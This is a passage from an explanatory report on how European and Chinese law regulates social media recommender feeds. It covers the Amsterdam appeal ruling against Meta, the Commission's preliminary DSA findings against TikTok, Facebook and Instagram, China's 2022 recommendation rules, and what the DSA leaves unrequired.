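On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The court rejected Meta's claim that the matter was no longer urgent after the election. It also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint about the small arrow that opens the feed menu on iPhones, because most people recognise such an arrow as a menu. Bits of Freedom also objected that the unprofiled feed lacked some of the app's functions, but it attached no claim to this objection, so the court did not decide whether a company may make the alternative feed less convenient.

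The penalty remains small for a company of Meta's size. Duffy reports that a fine of 6% of Meta's global revenue could exceed $12 billion, which implies revenue of about $550 million a day, and the daily penalty is roughly 0.02% of that. If the 4% of users still waiting counted as incomplete compliance, the penalty would have reached its original maximum on 19 February, and Meta would have had no further financial reason to hurry. The judgment doesn't state whether Meta owed anything, but the judges considered how quickly the company would reach the limit.

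Staff at Bits of Freedom then used the apps for months to see whether Meta was following the orders. In August 2026, the group described this in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's").

The case has not settled what the law means for the rest of Europe. Before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Digital Services Act, but said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had also asked the Dutch Supreme Court to review the ruling. According to Fabbri, a decision in Meta's favour could return Dutch users to the feeds used elsewhere in the EU. The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

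A permanent choice also requires the app to store the setting and read it on every visit. If the storage system failed and the app fell back to showing everyone the profiled feed, it would override the choice of those who had turned profiling off, without any error appearing. The unprofiled feed is the safer default, just as the strictest list is safer when a child's age rating is missing.

### The Commission's proceedings in 2026

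The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, had not published guidance on how to offer such a choice by the end of July 2026, when Fabbri was writing. It had invited bids in August 2025 for research on how people interact with recommenders, including how often they switch to a version without profiling. It has focused its enforcement on the risks of recommender design instead.

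In February 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok for addictive design. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July, the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7, reports that the Commission's proposals included switching off autoplay and infinite scrolling by default and making recommendations less "engagement-oriented". Meta said the Commission had overlooked the steps the company had taken to protect teenagers.

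A second finding against TikTok, in November 2026, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. The Commission objected to TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest.

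This is the feedback loop described earlier, applied to one person's feed. A user may watch a video about weight loss to the end because it is upsetting, and the log records the same long viewing time as for a video they enjoyed. A "not interested" button lets the user correct the record, but if TikTok's button were as weak as YouTube's in Mozilla's test, most of the similar videos would still be recommended. The Commission's approach puts the duty on the company, which can change the weights or limit how many such videos appear in a row.

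All three findings were preliminary when the Commission announced them, and the companies had the right to reply. A final decision against either company could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### China's recommendation rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, before the Digital Services Act became law. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them into English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Under Article 17, a company must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop providing them immediately. It must also let users select or delete the tags that describe their interests, so a user could remove "weight loss" directly instead of relying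 on the model to infer a loss of interest from clicks.

An off switch for recommendations is hard to define. The introduction to CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a translated Chinese commentary whose title describes the switch as a world first, mentions pitfalls and difficulties in carrying out China's rules. One difficulty is that a video app has to show its videos in some order, so switching off the recommender means sorting them another way, such as by date or popularity.

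China also requires companies to give staff a way to overrule the system, a choice European law leaves to the company. Article 11 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, in ETO's wording, requires companies to establish "mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice". It also requires them to promote information that conforms to mainstream values in prominent places such as front pages. Staff can therefore use overrides to spread approved opinions as well as to stop a dangerous video. The article does not require overrides to have a second person's approval, a public record or an expiry date, precautions that would let outsiders tell these uses apart.

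### What European law does not require

The Digital Services Act does not explicitly require platforms to have a tested fallback. A platform could offer every option in Articles 27 and 38 and still show an empty homepage when its recommender fails, as YouTube did in February 2026. Article 38 comes closest, because it requires very large platforms to keep a simpler feed working every day. That feed could replace the normal one in an outage, but the operator doesn't have to connect it to a circuit breaker or check that it can handle the load. If 2% of users normally choose it, sending everyone to it would multiply its traffic by 50.

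Companies also don't have to announce individual ranking failures to the public. They must publish reports on their risk assessments and yearly independent audits, but may remove confidential information. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission and the responsible national regulator can ask a company to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it. But no article sets a deadline for telling users that demotion has stopped working, or requires the company to say how many people saw the results. Regulators could have questioned Meta about Instagram's violent Reels in February 2025 without Meta having to explain the error to the public.

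The Act also does not set a minimum effect for a user control. A regulator could object to a button that misleads people, but nothing requires a company to measure how many unwanted recommendations "not interested" prevents. Any large platform could measure this by recruiting consenting users, ignoring the button for a randomly chosen few, and comparing what they see with what the others see, as Mozilla did from outside the platform with a browser extension.
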